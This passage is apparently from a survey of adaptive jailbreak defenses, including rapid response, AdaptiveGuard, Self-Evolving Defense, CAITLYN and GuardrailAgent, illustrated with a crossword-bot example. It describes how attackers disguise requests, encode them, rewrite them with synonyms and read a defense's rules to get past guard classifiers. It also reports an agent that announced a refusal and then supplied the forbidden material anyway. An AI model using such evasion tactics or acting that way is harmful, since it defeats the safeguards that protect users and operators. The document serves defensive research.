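The newspaper could consider more rules, but that would raise the limit on its mistakes. A guard classifier with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. If we count each setting as a candidate rule, the halving limit is 16 billion mistakes. Real classifiers learn from far fewer examples because attacks often resemble one another, but the worst-case limit must hold even when they don't.

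Even a set this large may not contain a perfect rule. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a mathematical search for gaps in three guard classifiers trained to detect toxic text, and reports gaps in all three. *BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a defense that steers a model's internal states toward a region it has learned to treat as safe. The paper offers no worst-case guarantee, explaining that this would require a perfect classifier for every possible prompt and answer.

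The right rule may also change when attackers invent a new technique, but Littlestone's model assumes it stays the same. If the rule changed every month and the learner started over each time, it would make at most ten mistakes a month.

Disguise is a deeper problem because an honest crossword reader might send exactly the same proofreading request as the one who cheated, so no rule based only on the text can get both cases right.

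Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study this situation through the example of loan applicants who take out extra credit cards to improve their scores. The applicants know the lender's current rule and adjust to it, and the lender sees only their adjusted profiles. The halving algorithm can then make a mistake in every round, because the evidence it uses to reject a rule comes from applicants who were responding to a different rule.

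Ahmadi and colleagues repair the algorithm, but its limit on mistakes now grows in proportion to the number of disguises available to an applicant. With 1,024 rules and 100 disguises, the limit is on the order of 690 mistakes, and no algorithm without randomness can guarantee fewer than 99. Someone who can freely reword a request has far more than 100 disguises. Randomizing helps over short periods. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) gives a limit that at first grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. But the choice of algorithm matters. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives an example with only two candidate rules in which a standard weighting method never stops making mistakes, because people respond to the classifier's past behavior.

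None of these limits accounts for how much harm a single mistake can do. If each successful attack has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the risk of at least one disaster is about 10% after ten successes and over 99% after 510.

Plaut and colleagues consider a learner that tries to avoid disaster and can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, it must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a disaster. But if the set of possible mentor policies has a finite Littlestone dimension, and whatever is safe for one input is probably safe for similar inputs, then the added risk compared with following the mentor shrinks toward zero, as does the share of inputs that require help. For an AI service, the mentor might be a slower, more careful check that runs before the user sees an answer. The similarity condition is doubtful for jailbreaks, because attackers work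 hard to make harmful requests resemble harmless ones.

No one appears to have published a mistake or regret bound for a defense against jailbreaks. Some defenses have other kinds of guarantees. SmoothLLM, for example, takes a majority vote over several randomly altered copies of a prompt. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), its guarantee holds only if the attack is in a suffix that stops working after a few character changes. An attack written in ordinary prose may not meet that condition.

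The closest practical work is *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025). A small model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the main model, and the rewriter keeps training while in use. In a test with one automated attack, a guard classifier classified 67% of answers as harmful with no defense, 40% with a fixed rewriter and 23% with one that kept learning.

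However, the rewriter learns only from requests that the main model refuses, which it treats as harmful. Littlestone's proof assumes that the learner receives feedback when it is wrong. Here a successful attack triggers no update, so the proof does not limit how often the attacker can repeat it.

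## How much can a classifier learn from one observed jailbreak?

The rewriter that Kaneko and colleagues built learns nothing from a successful jailbreak, whereas rapid response starts from one. Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response in 2024, noting that people had publicly broken many new defenses within hours of their release. If every defense has holes, a company can put more of its effort into finding each hole early and closing it along with similar ones.

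The process begins when the operator finds a successful jailbreak, after the user has received the answer. A language model then writes many variants of that jailbreak, and the operator uses them to update the defense and deploys the new version. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has adopted the method and shows that attackers can poison the variants.

### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

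Most reusable jailbreaks combine a harmful request with a trick that gets a model to answer it. *Proliferation* means writing variants that keep the trick and change the rest. Peng and colleagues gave a language model one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarized the trick, then wrote a jailbreak that applied it to the new request.

Suppose the crossword newspaper finds the reader who got the answer to 14 across by asking for a proofread. If it trains its guard on that one message, the guard may learn to block the words "14 across". But a language model can write 1,000 similar messages with different grids, missing answers and excuses, so that only the trick stays the same.

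Peng and colleagues asked for 1,000 variants per attack strategy, and many came out wrong. One was supposed to contain a dangerous request but instead asked for help making a device to warn the neighborhood of an emergency. The jailbreak half of the guard's training set was about as large as all the variants put together, so failures like this seem to have been included and labeled as jailbreaks, but the method still worked well.

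### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues compared five defenses. Each could draw on the observed jailbreaks, their variants and a collection of ordinary harmless requests.

| Defense | How it uses the jailbreaks and variants |
|---|---|
| Text filters | A language model writes a search pattern for each one, and gets up to five tries to match the jailbreak without matching harmless text. The system blocks any input that fits a pattern. |
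| Fine-tuned guard | The operator retrains a guard classifier on them, together with an equal number of harmless requests. |
| Embedding classifier | Software converts every input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A simple formula then separates jailbreaks from harmless requests. |
| Few-shot guard | The system finds the five stored jailbreaks most similar to a new input and shows them to the guard as examples before it decides. |
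| Protective suffix | A language model writes a short reminder that defeats each jailbreak. The system adds the reminder from the most similar case to each new input. |

The fine-tuned guard is the only one of the five that changes a language model's weights. Peng and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then adjusted the guard's cut-off so that the system would refuse about as many requests as before.

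A few-shot guard needs no training, so new examples can take effect as soon as the operator stores them. But each request then takes more computation, because the guard has to process five examples along with it.

### What one example achieved

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to compare the defenses against six attack strategies. Some disguise a request, for example by encoding it or hiding it inside another task. Others work gradually, over several messages or through a long series of examples. The targets were GPT-4o and two small models with downloadable weights, each protected by the same guard classifier.

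Each strategy produced three sets of attacks, using 100 different harmful requests for each. The defense could learn from a few successful attacks in the first set. The second set tested it on new attacks of the same kind. The third tested it on variants the researchers had chosen in advance, such as a different code or a different cover story.

With one example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced the success rate of same-kind attacks by 99.6% and of the preset variants by 93.6%. If both had originally succeeded half the time, they would now succeed 0.2% and 3.2% of the time. The success rate here is the share of individual test attacks that succeeded.

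After one example, the text filters also cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold. But they match particular wording, and they lost much more of their effect when the attack changed. The embedding classifier had the same weakness. The protective suffix sometimes worked better on the preset variants than on the original attacks.

Fine-tuning beat the few-shot guard on both tests at any given number of examples. The few-shot guard held up better against the variants than the text filters or the embedding classifier, but it wasn't one of the two methods Peng and colleagues singled out for learning well from a single example. One likely reason is that it uses only five examples for each decision, whereas fine-tuning uses thousands. It could still be useful as a stopgap while a retrained guard is being tested.

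Much of the fine-tuned guard's success comes from proliferation. Averaged across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without it and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 variants per strategy. For the comparison without variants, Peng and colleagues repeated the observed jailbreaks to make the training sets the same size, so the improvement came from more varied examples rather than more training.

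These figures also give a rough idea of how much one bare example helps. If same-kind attacks and preset variants succeeded equally often without the defense, the figures imply that this success rate was roughly 40%. Training on copies of one example per strategy would then have removed about two thirds of successful attacks, and the variants would have removed about nine tenths of the rest.

Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. The other defenses improved little.

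### The trick or its style?

All five defenses refused more harmless requests after the update, though the increase was small, especially for the fine-tuned guard. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They also used WildChat for the harmless half of the training data, and suggest the guard did well partly because it had adapted to that collection.

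A bigger problem with the test is that its version of WildChat had been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so it probably contains few harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. A guard could therefore pass the test even if it had learned to block a whole style of writing.

For the crossword bot, the training data might consist of 1,000 proofreading tricks and 1,000 ordinary requests for hints. The guard can classify all 2,000 correctly by blocking any message that contains a filled-in grid. If the test traffic also consists of requests for hints, the false positive rate will look low, even though the guard would block readers who really want a grid checked.

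Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system designed to avoid this. The security company Sangfor uses it to update a commercial guard. When a new jailbreak technique appears, a language model works out the rewriting rules behind it, then applies them to both harmful and harmless requests. Half of the roughly 4,000 training examples in each round are harmless, so the guard can't do well by treating the new style as a sign of danger.

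Some new threats involve an unfamiliar topic rather than a new disguise. The harmless examples are then all about the same topic as the harmful ones. For instance, if the harmful requests ask for help with gambling, the harmless ones might ask for material that discourages it.

Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples of a new threat before it starts, which makes the single example in RapidResponseBench look optimistic. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Sangfor's staff also write a description of the technique and have to ship a product that customers will tolerate. But a single jailbreak doesn't show which harmless requests resemble it, so the defender has to get that information elsewhere.

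### Updating on anything unfamiliar

Rapid response starts only after someone confirms that an attack succeeded. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to start earlier with *AdaptiveGuard*, which updates a guard whenever an input looks unlike the guard's training data. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer chatbot.

A test of LlamaGuard, a widely used guard classifier from Meta, motivated the work. LlamaGuard caught 72% of harmful requests in plain language, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers disguised the same requests in three different ways. If the disguises caused the drop, their strangeness might also make the attacks detectable.

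AdaptiveGuard measures strangeness by *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts how far an input is from the average, relative to how much inputs normally vary. Suppose requests to the crossword bot average 12 words with a standard deviation of 4, and contain one number on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two features are unrelated, a request with 20 words and one number is at distance 2. A request with 12 words and three numbers is at distance 4, although it differs from the average by only two numbers. The general formula is:

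d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of numbers that describes the input, μ is the average list for a group of training inputs, and Σ describes how much each number varies and which ones tend to vary together. AdaptiveGuard takes f from the activations of a small language model and computes its distances to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt. If the smaller distance is larger than 99% of the distances in the training data, AdaptiveGuard treats the input as unfamiliar.

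In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, the detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the inputs it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%.

However, the test was fairly easy. Transurban's customers tend to write short messages, so Yang and colleagues had trained the guard only on prompts shorter than 100 characters, and many jailbreaks are much longer. The researchers had also used 17,176 known jailbreaks to train the detector to recognize unfamiliar input. A customer who pastes in a long email or writes in another language might also set off the detector, but the ordinary prompts in the test were all of the familiar kind, so the test doesn't show how often that would happen.

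### Two steps to learn an attack

After detecting an unfamiliar jailbreak, AdaptiveGuard uses LoRA to train on it. Yang and colleagues fed it jailbreaks of one kind, one at a time, and after each update tested it on 50 others of the same kind. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its best detection rate, while LlamaGuard, trained in the same way, needed four (range 4 to 44).

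Attacks built on a fixed template took the fewest updates to detect, probably because the examples share most of their text. Attacks that used an encoding or a less common language took longer, and detection sometimes leveled off at a lower rate. One or two examples may therefore be enough to recognize a copied jailbreak but not a method of disguise that changes every word.

The experiment used only jailbreaks that the detector had already flagged. The median of two doesn't apply to jailbreaks the detector missed, because those would not have triggered an update. The training also excluded harmless messages that the detector flagged by mistake. On a live service, those messages would enter the training data unless someone checked the labels first, and the guard might learn to block them.

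Ming and colleagues point out that harmful content may look like ordinary traffic and never enter the update loop. This is the main weakness of using strangeness as the trigger. The proofreading request on the crossword bot would probably be missed, since people often ask chatbots to proofread things.

Retraining can also make a guard worse at what it could already do, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Yang and colleagues checked for it with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. On ordinary prompts, AdaptiveGuard's median score was 85% after its updates, and the score changed by no more than 0.4 points during them. The best LlamaGuard baseline scored 80%.

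When Yang and colleagues retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, it caught every jailbreak, but its F1 score on ordinary prompts fell to 80%. Two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so a guard that blocked every prompt would also score about 80%, on the usual definition of F1. The fully retrained guard may therefore have been blocking nearly everything. LoRA's five-point advantage could be the difference between a usable guard and a useless one, but a false positive rate would show this much more clearly.

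Yang and colleagues also trained one guard on all ten kinds of attack in sequence. It detected 100% of each kind, but they tested it on each kind just after it had learned it, so the results don't show whether the guard still caught the first kind after learning the tenth.

### Showing the main model how to refuse

A third approach uses no guard. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) keep a pool of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When a user sends a message, the system finds the most similar requests in the pool and adds them, with their refusals, to the main model's prompt as examples.

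The pool starts with 50,000 plain harmful requests. When the operator identifies a new jailbreak, it applies the trick to a batch of harmful requests, adds refusals and stores the results. For two of the three attacks in the study, the search found examples of the right kind of attack almost every time once the pool held 8 to 16 of them.

The main experiment used 100 examples of each of three new attacks. The data for two of them came from RapidResponseBench. The table shows the share of test attacks that succeeded, averaged over three small models.

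| Attack | No defense | Same refusal examples for every input | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request translated into another language | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Model persuaded to give warnings instead of refusing | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Request hidden inside another task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

On average, retrieving relevant examples works better than using fixed ones against all three attacks. But on one model, the attack that asks for warnings instead of refusals still succeeded 32.6% of the time, down from 42.9%. The pool contained 100 examples of that attack, so a model may not follow relevant examples even when it sees them.

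Chen and colleagues argue that this approach scales better than rapid response, because repeated fine-tuning is expensive and may cause forgetting. Several models can also share one pool, which is an advantage for a company that runs many. Cost is a weaker objection when the operator retrains only a small guard, and AdaptiveGuard's results with LoRA suggest that forgetting is manageable. Chen and colleagues compared retrieval with two defenses that use fixed prompts, but not with rapid response.

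Retrieval also takes time and memory. In one test, adding four retrieved examples raised the total time to answer a set of questions from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, and the search model used 29 gigabytes of memory. The main models did about as well as before on coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but those tests didn't measure whether a model shown examples of refusals starts refusing harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

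### Noticing a new attack

RapidResponseBench assumes that the operator finds successful jailbreaks. It uses a language model to judge whether each answer is harmful and treats that judgment as correct. Real operators can't be certain which attacks succeeded, and if they never notice a technique, the response latency is unlimited, however quickly the guard can retrain.

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how often software can tell that an attack is of a new type. Like AdaptiveGuard, their system uses Mahalanobis distance, but it compares prompts with several known types of attack and raises an alarm only if none fits. Evidence must also build up before the system raises an alarm, because a single odd prompt can occur by chance.

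They built two versions. The one that considers only the 12 most recent prompts detected 45.8% of the new types, and the one that uses the whole history detected 64.8%. When added to existing guards, the two versions stopped a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is a worthwhile improvement, but even the better version missed about a third of the new types. The streams also contained only attack prompts, with long runs from one source. On a real service, an attacker's prompts are mixed with those of many harmless users, which should make a new type harder to spot unless the operator can separate the traffic by account.

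Another way to find new jailbreaks is to test whether a suspicious prompt works on other requests. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) call this active monitoring in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Their software separates the possible trick from the request, attaches the trick to several questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The newspaper could do the same by swapping other clues into the proofreading message. If the bot gives away those answers too, the message is a jailbreak.

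Active monitoring needs no training examples, so it can find attacks unlike any seen before. It caught some computer-generated jailbreaks that a regularly retrained detector missed. But it was less accurate overall, missing 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts rather than to retrain a guard automatically.

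A system can also use the jailbreaks it detects to update its defenses. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes saving a prompt for future updates when the input check missed it but the output check caught the resulting answer. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes pairing each detected jailbreak with a refusal and training on the pairs during use. Neither design can learn from an attack that gets past every check.

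### Update steps are not minutes

One training step for AdaptiveGuard took 0.6 seconds, and the median attack needed two steps, or 1.2 seconds of training. Sangfor's system takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, which includes generating data, checking it and returning a new version to production.

Faster training helps little when other parts of the response are slow. Suppose an operator takes two days to notice a jailbreak and one hour to retrain the guard, and attackers then need nine hours to find another. By the L/(L + A) formula, a working attack exists 84.5% of the time. If retraining takes one minute instead, the share falls to 84.2%. If the operator notices the attack in one hour and still takes an hour to retrain, the share falls to 18%.

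An update that covers variants could help more than a faster update, since it would lengthen the attacker's next search. The 93.6% reduction on preset variants is encouraging evidence, but those variants were prepared before the guard was updated. A real attacker would test new variants against the updated guard and keep those that work. Even trying variants at random might be enough, because if each has an independent 3.2% chance of success, someone who tries 50 has an 80% chance that at least one gets through.

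Piet and colleagues tested more realistically how jailbreaks change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining reduced the overall share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged.

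The detector needed no human labels after the first month. It labeled each week's prompts itself, and the next version trained on those labels. This works when jailbreaks change gradually, because the detector can recognize a slightly altered version and learn from the alteration. If an attack is completely new, the detector labels it harmless and the next version trains on that error.

The people who wrote those jailbreaks were trying to get past ChatGPT, not this detector. Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker either doesn't know about the detector or makes no effort to evade it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a particular rapid response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

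## Can a defense that keeps learning hold off an attacker who keeps adapting?

On a live service, an attacker can try again after every update, and the operator can update again after every successful attack. To find out which side gains, researchers have to let both keep adapting, and few studies do. A test of Self-Evolving Defense (SED) comes close. In this system, Le and colleagues give an AI agent a growing set of written rules without changing its weights.

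### From a failure to a rule

SED starts with no rules. When the agent finishes a task, a judge reads the full record: the request, the agent's actions and whatever its tools returned. The judge is the same language model as the agent, called separately. If it decides the agent did something harmful, it notes the harm, how the attack worked and which passage shows this. SED stores nothing from harmless tasks or refusals.

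A language model then turns the failure into up to three policies. Each policy describes when it applies, what signs to check for and how to respond, but leaves out the exact wording of the attack. A policy for the crossword bot might be: "When a reader submits a grid for proofreading, correct the filled-in entries and leave the blank ones empty."

Next, SED files the policy in a tree that has general rules above specific ones. It compares the new policy's name with the existing names. If none is similar, the policy starts a new branch. Otherwise a language model merges the policy with an existing one, places it above one as a more general rule, or groups it with related policies under a shared parent. Suppose a second reader gets an answer by asking the bot to translate a nearly finished grid. The tree might then hold one rule about proofreading and one about translation, both under a general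 rule against filling in blanks as part of another task. That general rule could also stop an attack nobody has tried yet, such as asking for the grid in a different layout.

Before the next task, SED compares the request with the text of the policies and picks the three closest, with at most two from the same family. It adds these and their parent rules to the agent's instructions.

Le and colleagues added these parts one at a time to measure what each contributes. They tested the defense against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that succeeded on 98% of harmful goals against an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Showing the agent records of earlier successful attacks reduced this to 42%. Turning the records into policies reduced it to 28%, and arranging the policies in a tree reduced it to 18%. Most of the total reduction came from the records alone, but generalizing from them cut the remaining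 success rate by more than half.

### Results on three models

For the main comparison, Le and colleagues used harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and two attackers that revise their prompts after seeing the agent's answers. AutoDAN-Turbo searches for attack strategies it can reuse, and X-Teaming uses several language models that cooperate on a multi-turn conversation. The table gives the share of harmful goals each attacker achieved within a fixed number of queries.

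| Model | Attacker | No defense | Best of four static defenses | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

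SED has the lowest rate in every row, and by a very large margin on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the two models that were harder to attack, it beats the best static defense by less than four percentage points in three of four rows. One likely reason is that SED learns only from successful attacks, so it has less to learn from when a model already refuses most attacks.

The judge's quality alone doesn't explain the result. GuardAgent, a static defense, used the same language model to check each proposed action against a fixed safety specification, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 87.8% of goals against GuardAgent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

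Some attacks beat SED because it had no relevant rule to retrieve. In other cases the agent retrieved the right rule and did the harmful thing anyway. Once, it announced a refusal and then supplied the forbidden material as an illustration. Writing more rules would help when a rule is missing, but probably not when the agent fails to follow one it has.

SED's most impressive result was reducing the success rate of AgentDojo's prompt injections from 49% to 0.42%, but that test had no adaptive attacker. Other defenses with very low rates on the same fixed attacks failed badly when Nasr and colleagues let the attacker search for attacks that worked, so the HarmBench results are much better evidence of how well SED holds off an attacker who adapts.

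### Frozen and growing memory

SED might do well because it keeps learning, or because a few early lessons are enough. To test which, Le and colleagues ran X-Teaming against GLM-5.2 on one long stream of harmful goals. The attacker succeeded on 23.4% of the goals when there was no defense, 13.4% when the defense's memory stopped growing after the first 100 goals, and 9.4% when the memory kept growing.

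If the stream contained all 320 HarmBench goals that Le and colleagues used elsewhere, those rates correspond to 75, 43 and 30 successes. The frozen memory would then have prevented 32 successes, and continued learning another 13. A gap of 13 in a single stream is weak evidence that continued learning helps. If the two versions were equally good and their results independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

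But the totals may understate the value of continued learning, because the two versions had the same memory for the first 100 goals. Suppose 15 attacks succeeded in that stretch. Over the remaining 220 goals, the frozen version would then have allowed 28 and the growing version 15, about half as many.

The frozen memory was also unusually well prepared, because it had learned from 100 goals attacked by the same program it later faced. SED allows an operator to prepare in a similar way by attacking its own system before release and shipping the resulting rules. That may be enough while real attackers use techniques like the ones the operator tried. X-Teaming was the only attacker in the stream, so the results can't show how quickly a frozen memory goes out of date when a new kind of attacker arrives. Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED may be less effective against attacks that differ a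 lot from its past failures.

In a second stream, AutoDAN-Turbo attacked DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 goals. SED cut the attacker's successes from 98 to 10, and the median number of attack iterations per success rose from 3 to 11.5. Of two static defenses, Llama Guard 3 allowed 100 successes and SafeHarbor allowed 93, each with a median of four iterations. SED's failures included the earliest goals, when its memory was still empty, and a few isolated later ones.

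The median of 11.5 greatly understates how much harder the attacker's job became, because it leaves out the 90 goals the attacker failed to achieve. Le and colleagues list a budget of 50 for this attack. If the attacker used 50 iterations on each of its failures, it averaged about 5 iterations per success against the undefended model and about 460 against SED.

### Learning between runs

Because SED adds rules only between runs, an attacker who makes 50 attempts at one goal faces the same rules on the last attempt as on the first. If the twelfth attempt works, the attacker gets the answer before SED can add a rule in response.

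Le and colleagues also assume that requests arrive one at a time. On a busy service, many runs overlap, which brings back the problem of late labels. If 50 people are using the same new trick when it first succeeds, the new rule may come too late to stop any of them.

The judge must read every finished task, including harmless ones. On a set of coding tasks, it read 1,424 records and found 96 harmful, which SED condensed into 23 policies. Le and colleagues estimate that this learning adds roughly one extra reading of each record. During the tasks themselves, SED used less computation than the undefended agent because it refused harmful tasks early. Most of that saving would disappear on a service where nearly all tasks are harmless.

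Continued learning can also make the agent worse at harmless tasks. On the harmless tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark, the agent scored 66.9% without any memory, 64.7% with a frozen library learned from attacks, and 63.1% when SED kept learning from the harmless tasks. Some of these tasks had a legitimate goal but included a step that looked bad in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labeled them harmful, and SED then wrote rules that blocked similar tasks. The loss is small, but a frozen library avoids this kind of error.

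### Rules written as code

SED gives its rules to the agent and relies on the agent to follow them. *CAITLYN* describes a system that can write rules as small programs, which block suspicious text before the agent reads it. The system has a fast part and a slow part.

The fast part checks content from outside sources, such as files and web pages. Scripts first look for known patterns, which takes about a hundredth of a second. If they find nothing, a language model examines the text more carefully. The whole check took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds in one set of tests.

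The slow part runs when an attack gets through. A language model proposes new detection rules, and a verifier tests each one in isolation. A rule must catch every example of the new attack and flag no more than one of five harmless samples. If a rule fails, the model gets feedback and tries again, for up to five rounds. A final filter removes rules that are too broad.

To test the slow part, the researchers wrote 200 new prompt injections in nine families. With only the fast part running, the injections succeeded 77% to 79.5% of the time against three agents. After the slow part added four rules, the success rate fell to between 38.5% and 39.5%.

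The defense could learn from half of the 200 injections, so this isn't purely a test on new attacks. The improvement was also very uneven. On OpenClaw, one of the agents, 73 of the 77 attacks that no longer succeeded came from three families, which the new rules blocked completely. Four other families still succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. The remaining two families had never worked on any of the agents, even without a defense. An attacker who knew several of these families could get around the update by switching to one that still worked.

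A separate experiment presented the nine attack families one after another and measured only detection. The system could learn from half of the cases in each family, and the researchers kept the other 100 cases for testing. Detection on those 100 rose from 16% to 30%, while the false positive rate stayed at 1.6%. All 14 additional detections came from two families. Ten were from a family that had never succeeded against the agents, so the updates caught only four more attacks of a kind known to work.

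CAITLYN had difficulty writing good rules. In the experiment with the three agents, 59 of 77 synthesis runs ended without an acceptable rule. The other 18 produced 24 rules, and the filter removed 20 of them, leaving four. By default, CAITLYN waits 60 minutes between runs and allows ten a day, to keep attackers from running up the operator's costs. At that rate, 77 runs would take about eight days.

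### One turn each

The researchers also tested CAITLYN against an attacker who knew its new rules. A language model read the source code of the four rules and rewrote 113 injections that they had blocked, trying to get them through. It had up to five tries at each and learned only whether each version was blocked. In 50 cases it could not succeed, because the injection had to keep a target that the rules recognized, such as a particular address. It got 38 of the other 63 past the rules.

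The defense's one update caught all 38 but raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%, and the experiment ended before the attacker got another turn. The attacker had needed at most five tries per injection to evade the first set of rules, and might have evaded the new set just as easily. If every later update also added 1.6 percentage points, the false positive rate would pass 16% after ten updates. For some services, the rate may be higher than 2.0% even after one update, since CAITLYN blocked 13% to 19% of the harmless conversations in a benchmark where those conversations resemble attacks.

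The default limits would also favor a fast attacker. Suppose an attacker needs ten minutes to evade each new rule, and every synthesis run immediately produces a rule that works. Ten updates a day would block the attacker for 100 minutes, about 7% of the day. An operator can raise the limits, but would pay for more synthesis runs and probably see false positives build up faster.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) instead lets the attacker adapt last. It describes SkillSonar, a guard for agents that can load additional skills. After the researchers finished optimizing the guard, an automated attacker refined its attacks against it for three rounds. The attack success rate was 8.3% in the privacy category, compared with 43.3% without a guard. In the hardest category, it was 43.3%, compared with 53.3% without a guard. The guard couldn't adapt to these attacks, so the experiment measures how well it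 holds up after it stops learning.

### Learning from a second check

Both SED and CAITLYN need a way to detect attacks that get through. *GuardrailAgent* checks users' messages for jailbreaks, then checks the model's answers to find and store any that the first check missed. It also searches public datasets for jailbreaks and research papers for new attack methods, for example every week or month.

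The researchers tested these two sources of learning separately. When they added public material in 30 steps, the system matched existing guards after one or two and kept improving. When it started with nothing stored and learned only from its own feedback, the share of jailbreaks it detected in users' messages rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 jailbreaks.

The system learned quickly, but it worked best on attacks that hardly change. Several attacks insert different requests into a fixed template, and the system detected nearly all of these after a few examples. It did much worse on PAIR and TAP, in which a language model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's answers.

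The second check also misses most of what the first one misses. The researchers tested a version with full stores on jailbreaks known to have drawn harmful answers. The check on messages missed 13.7% of them, and the check on answers caught only 15.9% of those misses, so the system would learn nothing from the rest. The two checks together took about ten seconds, a long wait for a chatbot.

In a test with an adaptive attacker, a language model replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms until they no longer resembled the stored ones. Of these, 232 got past the comparison with stored jailbreaks, 48 got past the whole check on messages, and 20 drew a harmful answer. The rewriting made the attack less successful, with a success rate of 1.4% compared with 4.9% for the original jailbreaks.

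However, this attacker was trying to beat only one part of the defense. It stopped rewriting a message once it looked different enough from the stored ones, whether or not it would get past the other checks or still work as a jailbreak. An attacker who looked at the final answer could keep the rewrites that succeeded and build on them. The guard had also finished learning before the test, so the experiment doesn't show how the attacker and guard would have adapted to each other.

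### Training attacker and defender together

The two sides can go many more rounds if both are programs and the contest takes place before release. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. When the attacker finds a weakness, the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another. An attacker trained against a fixed defender can earn its reward by repeating whatever works. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained that way.

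*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a similar method but also stores cases in which either role failed. Training most often revisits the cases with the worst results and those practiced least. This could keep the defender from forgetting old attacks while it learns new ones.

Such training can find and fix weaknesses without exposing a real user to them. Researchers often call it "online" because the attacks are new in each round. But if the weights stop changing at release, the product is a static defense, however much it changed during training.

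In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked the released models from two co-training projects, LSA and MAGIC. Their attacker has about 200 strategies and can apply up to three in a row, which gives roughly eight million sequences. It learns from each failure which strategy to try next, and it adds new strategies by drawing on public sources and recombining old ones. It succeeded on more than 92% of harmful requests against each model. Training against one evolving attacker had given the models little protection against another with a wider range of strategies.

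Qi and colleagues then used their attacker to train a guard classifier. In each round, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests until the current guard mislabels them, and the guard trains on the results. The final guard caught an average of 95% of harmful inputs on nine benchmarks and let through nearly all ordinary harmless ones. But these benchmarks are fixed, and the results for LSA and MAGIC suggest that a different attacker might still get past the guard. Because the guard is a separate model, the operator could keep training it against the attacker after release and ship new versions without retraining the main model.

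### Which studies let both sides keep moving?

An experiment can include an adaptive attacker and a learning defense without letting them respond to each other more than once. The table shows what each side could do while the researchers measured the outcome.

| Experiment | Attacker | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, streams of goals | Revises its prompts throughout | Can add rules after each run |
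| Kaneko and colleagues, prompt rewriter | Revises its prompts throughout | Retrains during the run |
| *CAITLYN*, rewritten injections | Up to five tries per injection, then stops | One update, after the attacker stops |
| *CAITLYN*, nine families in order | Fixed attacks | Can add rules after each family |
| *GuardrailAgent*, feedback test | Attacks prepared in advance | Learns throughout |
| *GuardrailAgent*, synonym test | Up to 20 rounds of rewriting | Prepared in advance |
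| *Defense-as-Skill* | Three rounds of refinement | Fixed |
| Qi and colleagues, attack on LSA and MAGIC | Learns throughout | Fixed after co-training |

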